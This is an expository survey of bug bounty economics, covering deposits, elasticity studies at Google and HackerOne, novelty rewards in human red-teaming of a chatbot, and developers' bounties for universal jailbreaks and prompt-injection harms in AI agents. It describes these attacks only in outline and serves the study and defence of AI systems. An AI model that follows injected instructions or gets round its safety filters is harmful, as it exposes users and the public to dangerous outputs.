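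The deposit does not deter testers from submitting the better guess, and the buyer would have to check more than six such reports for every valid one. But if checking a report costs $100, a lost deposit covers that cost, provided the platform passes the money on to the buyer.

A deposit that is small compared with the bounty does little to deter false reports. Cantina's instructions give $10 as an example, and with that deposit the wild guess would still earn about $30 on average.

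When reviewers wrongly reject a valid report, an honest tester loses far more from the unpaid bounty than from the forfeited deposit. In the one-flaw example, an unskilled tester needed a $5,000 bounty to start searching. If reviewers wrongly reject one valid report in ten, the tester needs about $5,556. Adding a $100 deposit raises this only to $5,567. However, testers short of money may be unable to risk even a small deposit.

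A platform that keeps the deposits on rejected reports also earns money by rejecting them. The Ethereum cryptocurrency project avoids this by making testers destroy a small amount of its currency with each report. Because nobody receives this money, nobody gains by rejecting a good report. But testers don't get a refund for valid reports, so honest testers pay as much per report as careless ones.

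### When stricter rules cost the buyer

Such requirements make reporting harder for good testers as well as bad ones, but they don't affect attackers, who don't submit reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* adds this difference to Gal-Or and colleagues' model of the race between testers and attackers.

Expert testers join until their expected gain from searching just covers the cost of complying with the rules. More searching is assumed to produce more reports, so the buyer's checking costs rise in proportion to the experts' total search effort, at a rate *β*.

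In the base case, a severe flaw costs the buyer 30 if an attacker finds it first. Stricter rules raise each expert's cost of taking part from 0.1285 to 0.1750. With the bounty fixed at 20.46, the number of experts drops from 25.81 to 8.79. Those who stay have fewer rivals and search about 17% harder, but total effort still falls by 60%, or about 5.575 units.

If checking is free, the stricter rules raise the buyer's costs by 1.177. The buyer pays fewer bounties, but attackers win more races. If checking is not free, the buyer also saves 5.575*β* because there are fewer reports. The change in the buyer's costs is therefore

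1.177 − 5.575*β*.

At a *β* of 0.20, the buyer still loses 0.062. The loss becomes a saving at about 0.211, and at 0.40 the rules save the buyer 1.053. These figures are in the model's units, so a buyer cannot convert 0.211 into a price per report.

A platform could easily overlook the harm because each remaining expert's chance of being the first to find a severe flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, even though the experts as a group find less.

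These results assume that the buyer leaves the bounty unchanged. In the base case, a buyer who resets it never gains from the stricter rules. A buyer who wants fewer experts can cut the bounty, which also saves money, whereas under the stricter rules the buyer must pay more to keep any given number of experts. At a *β* of 0.20, the best bounty rises from 17.34 to 19.67, the number of experts falls from about 15 to 6, and the buyer's costs rise from 14.56 to 14.99.

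The loss shrinks as checking becomes more expensive and disappears when *β* reaches about 0.302. At and above that value, the best bounty attracts no experts, so the rules make no difference.

There is an exception when experts would take part even without a bounty, for example to gain recognition. The buyer can't cut the bounty below zero, so stricter rules may be the only way to reduce the number of reports. Similarly, at curl, reports kept coming after the rewards ended.

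The paper suggests a test that buyers can apply to their own records. The buyer multiplies the drop in valid reports of severe flaws by the cost of an attack. If the rules save more than this on bounties and checking, they have helped. For example, suppose the rules save $50,000 a year and the buyer receives two fewer valid reports of severe flaws. If an attack would cost $20,000, the rules were worthwhile. If it would cost $1 million, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might never have found those two flaws.

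The model's biggest omission is low-quality reports. It measures what happens when rules drive away experts, but leaves out the benefit of driving away people who send worthless reports. The threshold also depends on how often attackers win the race, which they do most of the time in the base case. If they win between 5% and 50% of races, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the rules would help a fixed-bounty buyer whose *β* is above 0.20.

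The results therefore don't show that existing rules do more harm than good. They support easier rules for testers with good records, such as Code4rena's exemption from having to submit runnable code. The paper similarly supports filters that remove bad reports without deterring good testers, but notes that they are hard to build. It cites a case where reviewers declined to pay for a report of leaked private keys because the finder hadn't proved the keys could be exploited, although proving it would have meant carrying out an attack.

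### When reviewers accept bad reports

Reviewers sometimes accept worthless reports. Suppose they accept 2% of them and the bounty is $1,000. A tester who knows that a report is worthless can still expect $20 from it, more than the $5 it costs to write. If AI cuts the writing cost to 5 cents, any bounty above $2.50 makes worthless reports profitable. With a $1,000 bounty, a $25 deposit that testers lose if their report is rejected would make worthless reports unprofitable at either writing cost.

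Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a related problem among engineers in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*. An engineer proposes a change to a product, and the firm launches it if it passes a noisy test. A bonus for each launch gives engineers a reason to test weak ideas, because some will pass by luck. Paying engineers a share of the change's long-run value would discourage this if they also bore the same share of any losses. Limited liability means they bear only part of that share, so they may still gain from testing a harmful idea.

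The best contract may therefore be a bonus, a share of the value, or both. If an idea's default value is zero, a bonus alone is best. This case seems closest to a bounty, since most suspected flaws turn out not to be real. But the result relies on each test costing the engineer enough that a modest bonus makes only good ideas worth testing. Reports that cost a few cents to write do not meet this condition unless the buyer adds a cost, such as a deposit.

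### Paying for a closer look

A buyer can spend less time checking reports by using a quick test to choose which ones to read closely. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are valid, and a computer can run any demonstration code included with them. The code works for 90% of the valid reports and 5% of the invalid ones. A buyer who reads only the reports with working code reads about 93 instead of 1,000. The buyer misses five real flaws but reads about two reports for each one confirmed, instead of 20. The savings will shrink if AI tools become able to write code that runs but demonstrates nothing important.

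*Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) studies contracts in which the buyer sees a free signal and can then pay for a second opinion. If the buyer decides in advance which signals call for a second opinion, a linear program can find the cheapest payments. Finding the best rule for when to get a second opinion as well is NP-hard in general, but manageable if the worker has only a few possible actions.

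Inspection costs can consume the entire gain from a project. In an example adapted from the paper, a worker can create something worth $2,000 for $1,000 of effort, but the buyer must spend another $1,000 to verify the work. The buyer pays $2,000 in total for the work and the inspection, and so gains nothing.

If the buyer inspects a random tenth of the work and pays $10,000 for good work when it inspects, the worker's expected pay stays the same but the average inspection cost falls to $100. The buyer can always save a little more by inspecting less often and paying more when it does, so there is no best contract, as with the lottery over payment schedules. Garbuz and colleagues show that a best contract exists again if inspected work never earns more than uninspected work with the same first signal.

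Neither version suits a bounty very well. In the example, the buyer gets the value of the work without inspecting it, but a flaw report is useless to a buyer who hasn't read it. And if accepted reports could earn no more than unread ones, the buyer would have to pay for unread reports too, which would attract more low-quality ones.

### One flaw, several reports

Paying per report also gives testers a reason to split one finding into several. Suppose a single coding mistake affects three pages of a website and the bounty is $1,000 per report. A tester who reports each page separately could earn $3,000, and the buyer has three reports to check.

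The buyer can prevent this by paying once for all the reports that a single fix would resolve. But the buyer may not know that the reports share a cause until someone investigates them, and a tester can make them look independent by using several accounts. Code4rena's *Judging criteria* lists resistance to Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many, as one of the three main goals of its judging system.

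Testers can also exploit severity grades by splitting one serious flaw into several lesser ones. To prevent this, the buyer must pay at least as much for the serious flaw as its parts would earn in total if reported separately. This is another linear constraint, so the buyer can add it to the program that computes the payments.

GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) lists the rates for an elite group of testers: $1,000 for a low-severity flaw, $7,500 for medium, $20,000 for high and at least $30,000 for critical. A tester would earn more by splitting a medium flaw into low ones only if there were at least eight of them. But if two high flaws combine into a critical one, a tester could earn $40,000 by reporting them separately, which is more than the combined report would earn unless GitHub pays well above its $30,000 minimum.

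To join the group, a tester needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. A tester with a single high-severity finding could therefore qualify by splitting it into four medium-severity reports. Limits on open reports discourage this a little, since each report takes up a place the tester could have used for another flaw.

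## How testers respond to rewards

To set a bounty with any of the models so far, the buyer has to know how testers will respond to it. Researchers have mostly measured this response by counting the flaws testers find at different rewards. They report it as an elasticity, the percentage change in flaws found divided by the percentage change in the reward. With an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the reward yields 20% more flaws. This measure differs slightly from the response in the models, which is how much more testers search, because a count of flaws leaves out every search that failed.

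### Google's reward increase

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, which it had not changed substantially since 2013. The top reward went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important products hardly changed. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) used Google's internal records to compare the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. They counted distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities instead of reports, and left out flaws that testers found through special grants and events. For comparison, they tracked two other Google programmes whose reward tables stayed the same, one covering abuse of its services and the other covering open-source software.

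| Flaws | Change in number found per month | Change in average payment | Elasticity (confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | +37% | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | +55% | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | +211% | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | about +900% | about +124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

"High merit" is a label that Google's reviewers give to exceptional reports. Tier 0 covers the products where a flaw would have global impact. The two changes in the Tier 0 row follow from other figures in the paper, which imply that testers found six such flaws in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. The elasticity of 7.24 is based on very few flaws, as its wide interval suggests, so the direction of the response is much clearer than its size.

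In the comparison programmes, the number of flaws found rose by 11%, and no category of flaw showed a statistically significant change. Wang and colleagues also tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, beyond any existing trend. They found a jump of about 2.3 flaws a month for Tier 0. For all flaws together, the estimated jump was 10 a month, but the interval ran from −8 to 28. This test could miss a real effect because a serious flaw can take months to find, so extra searching in July might produce nothing until the autumn.

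The rise in Tier 0 may partly reflect how Google sorts flaws. Its earlier reward table had no tiers and grouped products differently, so the comparison depends on whether the older flaws were sorted consistently. As the shares of Tiers 0 and 1 rose, the share of Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google products, fell from about 29% to 14%, even though Tier 2 rewards had also risen, in some cases by as large a percentage as Tier 0 rewards. Testers may have moved to the products with the highest rewards in dollars, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or reviewers may have placed similar flaws in higher tiers than before. High-merit reports, which don't depend on the tiers, also tripled, although reviewers judge merit too.

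Another complication is that Google gave its Cloud products a separate programme in October 2024, with its own publicity and similar rewards. The main results treat the two programmes as one. When Wang and colleagues remove all Cloud flaws, which had made up about 40% of the total, the overall increase disappears, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit flaws remain. A large grant in December may have held down the non-Cloud total by drawing some of the best testers away from ordinary bounty work.

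Google's ordinary payouts rose from an average of about $53,000 a month to $202,000, and testers found about 13 more flaws a month, so each additional flaw cost roughly $11,500. That is nearly three times the new average payment of $4,175, because Google also paid more for flaws that testers would have found at the old rates. A buyer in the one-flaw example faced the same problem when raising the bounty to recruit unskilled testers. This calculation does not account for the more valuable mix of flaws that Google received.

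### Who found the extra flaws

Wang and colleagues call testers veterans if they had submitted a report before the increase in rewards. After the increase, veterans' contribution to Tier 0 and high-merit flaws grew significantly. Their share of all flaws stayed in line with earlier periods, so the higher rewards seem to have redirected them towards harder targets more than they increased their total output.

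The number of newcomers each month hardly changed. Most newcomers still never found a valid flaw, but the group that joined after the increase in rewards included more people who found many flaws in their first six months. The difference was not due to one exceptionally productive tester.

Few of these newcomers came from Google's other programmes. Testers who switched between programmes found a negligible share of the flaws, and none of the most productive newcomers had switched. Google's data do not show whether the newcomers came from other companies' programmes. Wang and colleagues think this is plausible, and know of no major competitor that changed its rewards at the time. If so, part of Google's gain came at other companies' expense, and a general rise in bounties would produce less extra searching than Google's increase did.

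The paper explains its results by dividing testers into two kinds. Professionals respond to money, while incidental testers report what they happen to notice and need only enough to cover the trouble of writing it up. This fits the results well, but the study infers a tester's kind from what they found, without observing their skill or hours. In a constructed example, one tester searches four times and finds a flaw half the time, and another searches ten times and finds one a fifth of the time. Both can expect to find two flaws, so they would look the same in Google's records even though the first is more skilled and the second works harder.

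The productive newcomers could therefore be more skilled than earlier ones, or similar people who put in more hours because the pay was better. Wang and colleagues mention both possibilities, which have different consequences for a buyer who later cuts rewards. If higher rewards attract experts with good offers elsewhere, as in Gal-Or and colleagues' extension of the race model, a cut would drive those experts away. If the newcomers are ordinary testers working longer hours, a cut would mostly reduce their effort. To tell which is true, the buyer would need a measure of skill that doesn't depend on hours, such as results on a standard set of planted flaws.

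### A low elasticity on HackerOne

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) gives the first academic estimate of how strongly the supply of reports responds to bounties. It uses more than 3,800 monthly observations of programmes on HackerOne between August 2014 and January 2020. The median bounty was $367, much smaller than Google's, and the median programme received four valid reports a month.

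The estimates come from a regression, not from a study of a particular change in rewards. The regression estimates how the number of valid reports varies with the bounty while holding factors such as the programme's age and the company's industry constant. An increase of one in the logarithm of the bounty goes with about 0.79 more reports a month, or 0.68 when the regression compares each programme only with itself. Dividing by four reports a month gives elasticities of 0.20 and 0.17, in line with the published range of 0.1 to 0.2 at the median. A programme that doubles its bounty can expect about one extra report every two months.

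Cause and effect are hard to separate in such data. For example, receiving many reports slows a company's responses, and a successful platform attracts new programmes. Sridhar and Ng addressed these two problems with instruments, which are outside sources of variation that should affect reports only through the factor in question. They used the number of publicly reported data breaches in the previous nine months as the instrument for the number of new programmes, and the company's response time three months earlier as the instrument for its current response time. They had no instrument for the bounty, so cause and effect are least well separated in their estimate of the elasticity.

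The regression also omits how severe the flaws were and how much of each product testers could search. Severe flaws pay more but are harder to find, so months with high average bounties may have fewer reports for that reason alone. Sridhar and Ng therefore expect the true elasticity to be higher than their estimate. However, the effect is no longer distinguishable from zero when they use the bounty in dollars instead of its logarithm and compare each programme with itself. HackerOne funded the research and employed one of the two authors at the time, though they say they were free to report their results.

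Sridhar and Ng conclude that testers are largely motivated by things other than money, such as experience and reputation. That may be true, but a low elasticity is weak evidence for it, because elasticity can be low even when testers care only about money, as they do in the one-flaw example. If half of those testers are skilled, raising the bounty from $1,667 to $5,000 brings in the unskilled half and increases the chance of discovery from 30% to 40%. The chance rises by a third while the bounty rises by 200%, so the elasticity is 0.17. The response is small because the extra testers are bad at finding the flaw.

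### Do the two studies disagree?

Google's elasticity of 0.21 for all flaws together is almost the same as the HackerOne estimate. The large elasticities are for Tier 0 and high-merit flaws, and the HackerOne study could not separate flaws by importance. A weak overall response can hide a strong response for serious flaws. In a hypothetical example, testers find 90 minor flaws at $500 each and 10 serious ones at $5,000 each. The buyer then doubles the reward for serious flaws, and testers find twice as many.

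| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor flaws | 90 | 90 |
| Serious flaws | 10 | 20 |
| Average payment | $950 | $2,227 |

The elasticity for serious flaws is 1. The overall elasticity is 0.07, because the total number of flaws rose by only 10% while the average payment rose by 134%. The average payment rose partly because the reward went up and partly because testers now find more of the expensive flaws. This second effect makes testers as a whole look less responsive than they are.

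The average payment is an unreliable measure of price. Google's figures show that it rose by 76% in the comparison programmes, although their reward tables had not changed. Sridhar and Ng also use a programme's typical payments to measure price, so their estimate has the same weakness.

The close match between the two overall figures is therefore partly luck. If Google's main programme would have grown by 11% anyway, like the comparison programmes, its elasticity would be about 0.15. Without the Cloud flaws, it would be near zero. The studies also count different things, valid reports in one and distinct vulnerabilities in the other. Google's figures cover the six months after one large, well-publicised reward increase, while the HackerOne figures combine more than five years of smaller differences within and between programmes.

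The reward levels may matter most. Doubling a $367 bounty adds too little to pay a specialist for weeks of work, whereas Google added tens of thousands of dollars to its top rewards. Sridhar and Ng report that HackerOne's programme managers thought the best testers were the most sensitive to price and newcomers the least, and Google's results fit that impression. A buyer who mainly wants more reports of any kind should expect little from a higher bounty, but one looking for a few very serious flaws has reason to raise only the top rewards.

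### Why discoveries slow down

A programme's bounty has to counteract a decline in discoveries that begins soon after launch. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* measures this decline in 35 public programmes on HackerOne. After an initial burst, the weekly rate of discoveries in a typical programme falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. The rate in week 10 is about 40% of the rate in week 1, and the rate in week 100 is about 16% of it. Some programmes departed from this pattern. For example, Twitter's rate stayed almost constant.

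Sridhar and Ng also find that programmes at the 75th percentile of age receive about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th percentile, a large gap when the median programme receives four. At Google, Tier 0 and high-merit discoveries seem to have tapered off later in 2025, perhaps because testers had already found the flaws that the higher rewards made worth looking for.

Each tester's own prospects in a programme also worsen, so testers do better to switch programmes than to keep searching in the same one. *Given Enough Eyeballs* takes the total reward a tester has collected after *k* finds and multiplies it by how often testers reach that many. Within one programme, the total grows like *k*^1.40, because later finds pay more, but the frequency falls like *k*^−1.85. The product therefore falls like *k*^−0.45, and at the tenth find it is about 35% of its value at the first.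 Across all of a tester's programmes, the product rises like *k*^0.19 and is about 55% higher at the tenth find than at the first.

Testers may be running out of ideas, as suggested earlier, but the data do not include the hours they spent. Someone who stopped after three finds may have lost interest while still able to find a fourth. A higher bounty could bring back a bored tester more easily than one who has nothing left to try.

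Programmes with twice as many testers had about 2.14 times as many discoveries, whereas in the contest models each extra tester adds less than the one before. The comparison between programmes cannot show whether the models are wrong, because a product with more flaws will both attract more testers and yield more discoveries.

New programmes give testers an alternative to existing ones. In the study's simplest regression, each programme launched in a given month is associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng find no significant effect and object that the earlier result could reflect reverse causation, with companies joining HackerOne because existing programmes were receiving many reports. But that would make launches coincide with more reports at existing programmes, so it would tend to hide a fall rather than create one. A more likely reason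 for the disagreement is that Sridhar and Ng's data include private programmes, whose invited testers may be more loyal, and cover a later period, when HackerOne had many more testers.

*Given Enough Eyeballs* recommends recreating the burst of activity at a launch whenever a product gets a major update, by pointing testers to the new code and temporarily raising rewards. This seems better than raising the bounty on a product that hasn't changed, because new code contains new flaws. The study offers little evidence on how large the increase should be, because its regressions use one average bounty for each programme's whole life and so cannot show what happens when a programme raises its rewards.

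### Paying for novelty

If testers tend to find the same flaws, a buyer could pay more for findings that differ from earlier ones. Paying only the first person to report a flaw is a crude version of this. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) tried a finer version in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*. They preregistered two experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned main analyses in advance. Participants chatted with a small language model from the company Mistral and tried to make it produce harassing replies.

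The draft reports over 200 participants in the experiments, but it also reports recruiting 521 people for the first and 554 for the second through Prolific, a website that supplies volunteers for online studies. Each participant had three chats with the model. After each reply, software gave the reply a harassment score from 0 to 1 and a novelty score based on how far its meaning was from that of the most similar earlier reply.

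A control group earned a fixed payment plus a bonus multiplied by the harassment score. In the treatment group, the bonus was also multiplied by the novelty score, which participants could see. The novelty score ranged from 0 to 1 in the first experiment, so treated participants could earn no more than the control group for the same harassment score. In the second experiment it ranged from 1 to 2, so they earned at least as much.

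The main measure of success was harassment multiplied by novelty, averaged over the best reply from each chat. Rehse and colleagues expected the novelty reward to raise it, but the control group did better in both experiments. Treated participants drew out less harassment, and their best replies were slightly but not significantly more novel. One-sided tests of the control group's advantage gave p-values of 0.025 and 0.037, but these tests ran in the opposite direction to the prediction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, so the evidence that novelty rewards backfire is fairly weak. There is stronger evidence that they failed to help, since the control group did better both times.

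The results for variety are mixed:

- **Messages.** Treated participants wrote slightly more varied messages to the model, and the difference was statistically significant.
- **Replies.** The model's replies were no more varied overall, though the two groups' replies dealt with different subject matter on average. Treated participants may have shared the same ideas about what would count as new.
- **Successful replies.** Among replies above a minimum harassment score, those in the treatment group were more novel. This is not a clean comparison, because the reward also changed which attempts succeeded.

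Rehse and colleagues also report that the novelty reward yielded more novel harassment per unit of bonus in the first experiment and less in the second. The payment formulas alone could produce both results. A reply with a harassment score of 0.8 and a novelty of 0.5 (1.5 on the second experiment's scale) has a novelty-weighted harassment of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in every case.

| Payment rule | Bonus paid, as a multiple of the full bonus | Novelty-weighted harassment per full bonus |
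| --- | --- | --- |
| Control group | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Novelty reward, first experiment | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Novelty reward, second experiment | 1.2 | 0.33 |

The first novelty reward looks twice as efficient as the control, and the second looks a third less efficient, even though the reply is identical. To learn whether a novelty reward improves efficiency, a buyer would have to compare rules that cost the same on average.

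The second experiment offered more money than the first but a weaker incentive to seek novelty. Raising novelty from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the bonus by 50% in the first experiment but by only 14% in the second, where the multiplier rose from 1.4 to 1.6. Treated and control participants did not differ significantly in the number of messages they sent, which suggests similar effort, though message counts are a poor measure of how hard they thought.

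The paper's explanation is that people struggled to pursue two goals at once. Getting the model to harass anyone was already hard, and most failures came from low harassment scores. A buyer could pay for novelty only when the reply reaches a minimum level of harm, or ask testers to look for new topics first and harmful replies afterwards. Neither remedy has been tested yet.

Rehse and colleagues also conclude that recruiting skilled testers is essential. The experiments did not test this, because they did not select participants for skill or measure skill separately from performance. Skilled testers might handle the two goals better, or might already vary their approach without extra pay. Several tables are missing from the draft, so the size of many effects is hard to judge.

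### Instructions as well as pay

The treatment group in these experiments also read instructions to look for novel replies and saw a novelty score after each one. The control group did neither, so any difference between the groups could come from the wording of the task as well as from the money.

The wording of instructions can matter a good deal, at least for machines. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) first reviewed 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 used human testers. Some instructions only asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with definitions and examples. Time limits ranged from half an hour to two weeks, and incentives ranged from fixed pay and prize money to appeals to help AI safety. This review is the study's only evidence about people, and it describes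 what organisers asked for without measuring how testers responded.

The measured effects come from simulations in which an AI model played the tester. Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave all 45 versions to the same attacking model, which produced 22,500 attacks on five target models. Another AI model judged the 20,812 usable results.

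| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Harm named broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The experimenters controlled only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Whether the instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from, so those comparisons are between documents that also differ in many other ways, and running thousands of attacks does not make up for having only five originals. However, the main patterns appeared again when a stronger commercial model carried out the attacks.

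People may respond differently from the attacking model in the simulations. An example that gives a model a pattern to copy might inspire a human tester or narrow their search. A definition of harm might trigger the model's safety training, which a person doesn't have. The simulations also could not test incentives, because the attacking model received no pay. To measure the effect of a novelty reward on people, an experimenter could give all testers the same instructions and show them their novelty scores, but pay only half of them for novelty.

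## Rewards for jailbreaks and safety failures in AI systems

Ordinary security bounties seldom pay a tester for getting a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, because doing so doesn't involve breaking into the developer's computers. In 2024 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offered legal protection to people who studied such failures in good faith, but paid them only in very limited cases. The largest AI developers now offer separate rewards for finding safety failures.

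These rewards cover harmful actions by AI agents, systems that browse, send email or run code on a user's behalf, as well as jailbreaks. An agent can cause harm through prompt injection, where an attacker places instructions in something the agent will read and the agent follows them instead of the user's.

### What developers pay for

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and a similar programme that OpenAI (2026) announced in July pay for universal jailbreaks that draw out dangerous information about biology. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme for other safety failures, which pays up to $7,500 according to SecurityWeek. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes a public programme for AI flaws that Google launched in 2025. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise Google's top reward to $30,000, according to TechRadar's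 *Google launches AI bug bounties*. 0DIN, a programme backed by the software organisation Mozilla, buys flaws in many developers' models. A directory entry, CyberSecTools' *0DIN AI Bug Bounty*, lists its rates.

| Programme | What it pays for | Entry | Top reward | Lesser findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks, tested on set biology questions | By application, with a confidentiality agreement | $35,000 | Sliding scale |
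| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks, tested on a set biology challenge | By application, with a confidentiality agreement | $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI, safety | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | Public | $7,500 | Lower amounts |
| Google, AI | Harmful actions by AI products, data theft, model theft and similar flaws | Public | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Depends on the flaw and the product |
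| 0DIN | Jailbreaks and security flaws in AI systems | Research community of over 2,300 | $15,000 | $500 to $5,000 |

Google and OpenAI exclude jailbreaks from their public programmes. Anthropic's public security bounty also excludes them, although Anthropic invites people to email it any they find. 0DIN pays $500 for getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, and more for attacks that work across several models. It uses the jailbreaks it buys to create tests and warnings for its customers, so its business resembles that of the early vulnerability brokers.

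Anthropic's programme tests a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which follow a written list of principles about which content is allowed. Accepted testers receive the biology questions and free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with the filters. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy using an internal rubric, and has the final say on what counts. Testers may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to discuss the questions, the filters or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed.

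OpenAI launched its biology programme in July 2025, offering $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten questions with a single prompt and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts (OpenAI, 2025). It kept both prizes when testing GPT-5 that September (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and replaced the fixed $10,000 prize with smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the top reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent.

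Testers can also win prizes for jailbreaks in contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a $300,000 prize fund for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies.

### What testers have found so far

Anthropic has published the most detailed results. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. It later reported that 183 active participants had together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the system, and that none of them had used a single jailbreak to get answers to all ten forbidden questions.

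Anthropic then opened a demonstration version with eight levels to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025. By its account, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to pass them. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total. That comes to about $15 per hour of searching, but nearly all participants earned nothing. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later program that offered up to $25,000 for breaking an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

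OpenAI's July 2026 announcement does not mention any winners, payouts or number of participants from the earlier biology rounds, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI doubled the reward because nobody had won or because it wanted to encourage more searching.

In the first year of its AI bounties, Google (2025) received over 150 reports, paid more than $55,000, and found that one report in six led to key improvements. A live hacking event produced 35 reports and more than $87,000 in rewards. The average reward was about $370 per report in the ordinary programme and $2,500 at the event, though Google's figures don't show whether the event had better testers, higher rates or easier targets. Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws by the time it launched a dedicated programme for them. It paid over $17 million across all its programmes in 2025 alone, according to its *VRP 2025 Year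 in Review*.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

Many software flaws appear every time someone repeats the same steps, but an AI model's output is partly random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal in one chat and a harmful answer in the next. A report of a safety failure is therefore a claim about how often the failure happens, and the developer must run the prompt several times to check that claim.

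Jailbreaks are also harder to fix reliably than faulty code, because a filter trained to stop one jailbreak may miss a reworded version. Misuse of Google's ordinary products poses a similar problem. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain that the risk is often inherent to a feature, and that the company needs to protect the feature against large-scale misuse rather than remove it.

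The value of a finding depends on how many other jailbreaks exist. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has a 5% chance of finding any particular jailbreak and succeeds by finding at least one. If only one exists, blocking it reduces the attacker's chance of success from 5% to zero. If 50 exist and the chances of finding each are independent, blocking one reduces that chance only from 92.3% to 91.9%. A developer who learns enough from one report to block the whole group gains far more than one who blocks a single prompt.

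Duplicates are hard to define for jailbreaks. Anthropic's security bounty pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. But two jailbreaks may have no identifiable shared cause even if they look alike, so the developer has to judge whether the second is novel.

People can also disagree about how serious a failure is. An alarming answer may be wrong, vague or available in any library. OpenAI excludes from its rewards rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine. For biology, OpenAI and Anthropic avoid some arguments by choosing the questions in advance, but an expert still has to judge the answers.

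Proving a failure may itself be dangerous. A tester can demonstrate prompt injection safely by attacking their own test account, as OpenAI's rules require, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. But the most convincing proof of a biology jailbreak is a set of accurate answers that nobody should have. The tester sees those answers before the developer does and keeps that knowledge even under a confidentiality agreement.

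### One large prize

The biology programmes offer a large reward for a universal jailbreak and promise little for anything less. This mainly attracts skilled testers. In a constructed example, a search costs $5,000 and has these results:

| Result | Skilled tester | Less skilled tester |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal jailbreak | 10% | 1% |
| Partial jailbreak | 40% | 30% |
| Nothing | 50% | 69% |

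If the only reward is a $50,000 prize for a universal jailbreak, a skilled tester expects to earn $5,000 and just breaks even, while a less skilled tester expects $500 and stays out. That prize would have to be $500,000 to attract both, but a reward of about $16,100 for either sort of jailbreak would be enough. As in the linear program for two flaws, the cheapest way to recruit less skilled testers is to pay for what they often find.

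The disadvantage is that a skilled tester is four times as likely to end up with a partial jailbreak as with a universal one. Suppose writing up a partial jailbreak takes $500 worth of time, and the tester thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer will pay $2,000 for it. The expected award is only $400, so the tester doesn't write it up, and the developer never learns of a method that might get the model to answer three dangerous questions out of five.

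If the developer guaranteed the $2,000, the tester would report every partial jailbreak and gain an average of $600 per search after the cost of writing. The developer could then reduce the top prize to $44,000 and still attract skilled testers. Its expected payment would rise from $5,000 to $5,200 per search, and it would learn of a partial jailbreak in 40% of searches. Less skilled testers would still stay out, since they would expect to gain only $890 from a $5,000 search. (The example ignores the cost of writing up a universal jailbreak, which the prize easily covers.)

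OpenAI's old $10,000 prize was a guarantee of this sort for teams that needed several prompts. Anthropic's sliding scale is closer to a partial award than pure discretion is. However, testers cannot see the rubric, and under the programme's terms Anthropic is interested only in jailbreaks that reveal substantial amounts of harmful information.

The number of winners matters too. Anthropic pays for each novel universal jailbreak, whereas OpenAI, under its earlier terms, paid only for the first. A tester who joined one of OpenAI's rounds late had reason to worry that someone had already won.

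### Vetted entry

A developer that approves each tester in advance no longer needs a low bounty to deter unskilled testers, so it can offer a large reward without receiving thousands of careless reports. It also knows who each tester is, which makes it harder for one person to use several accounts.

Vetting can also screen for harmful intent, which pay cannot. A person who wants to build a weapon would want to see the biology questions and practise on the filters, whatever the bounty. No payment schedule in the earlier models separates this person from an honest tester with the same skill.

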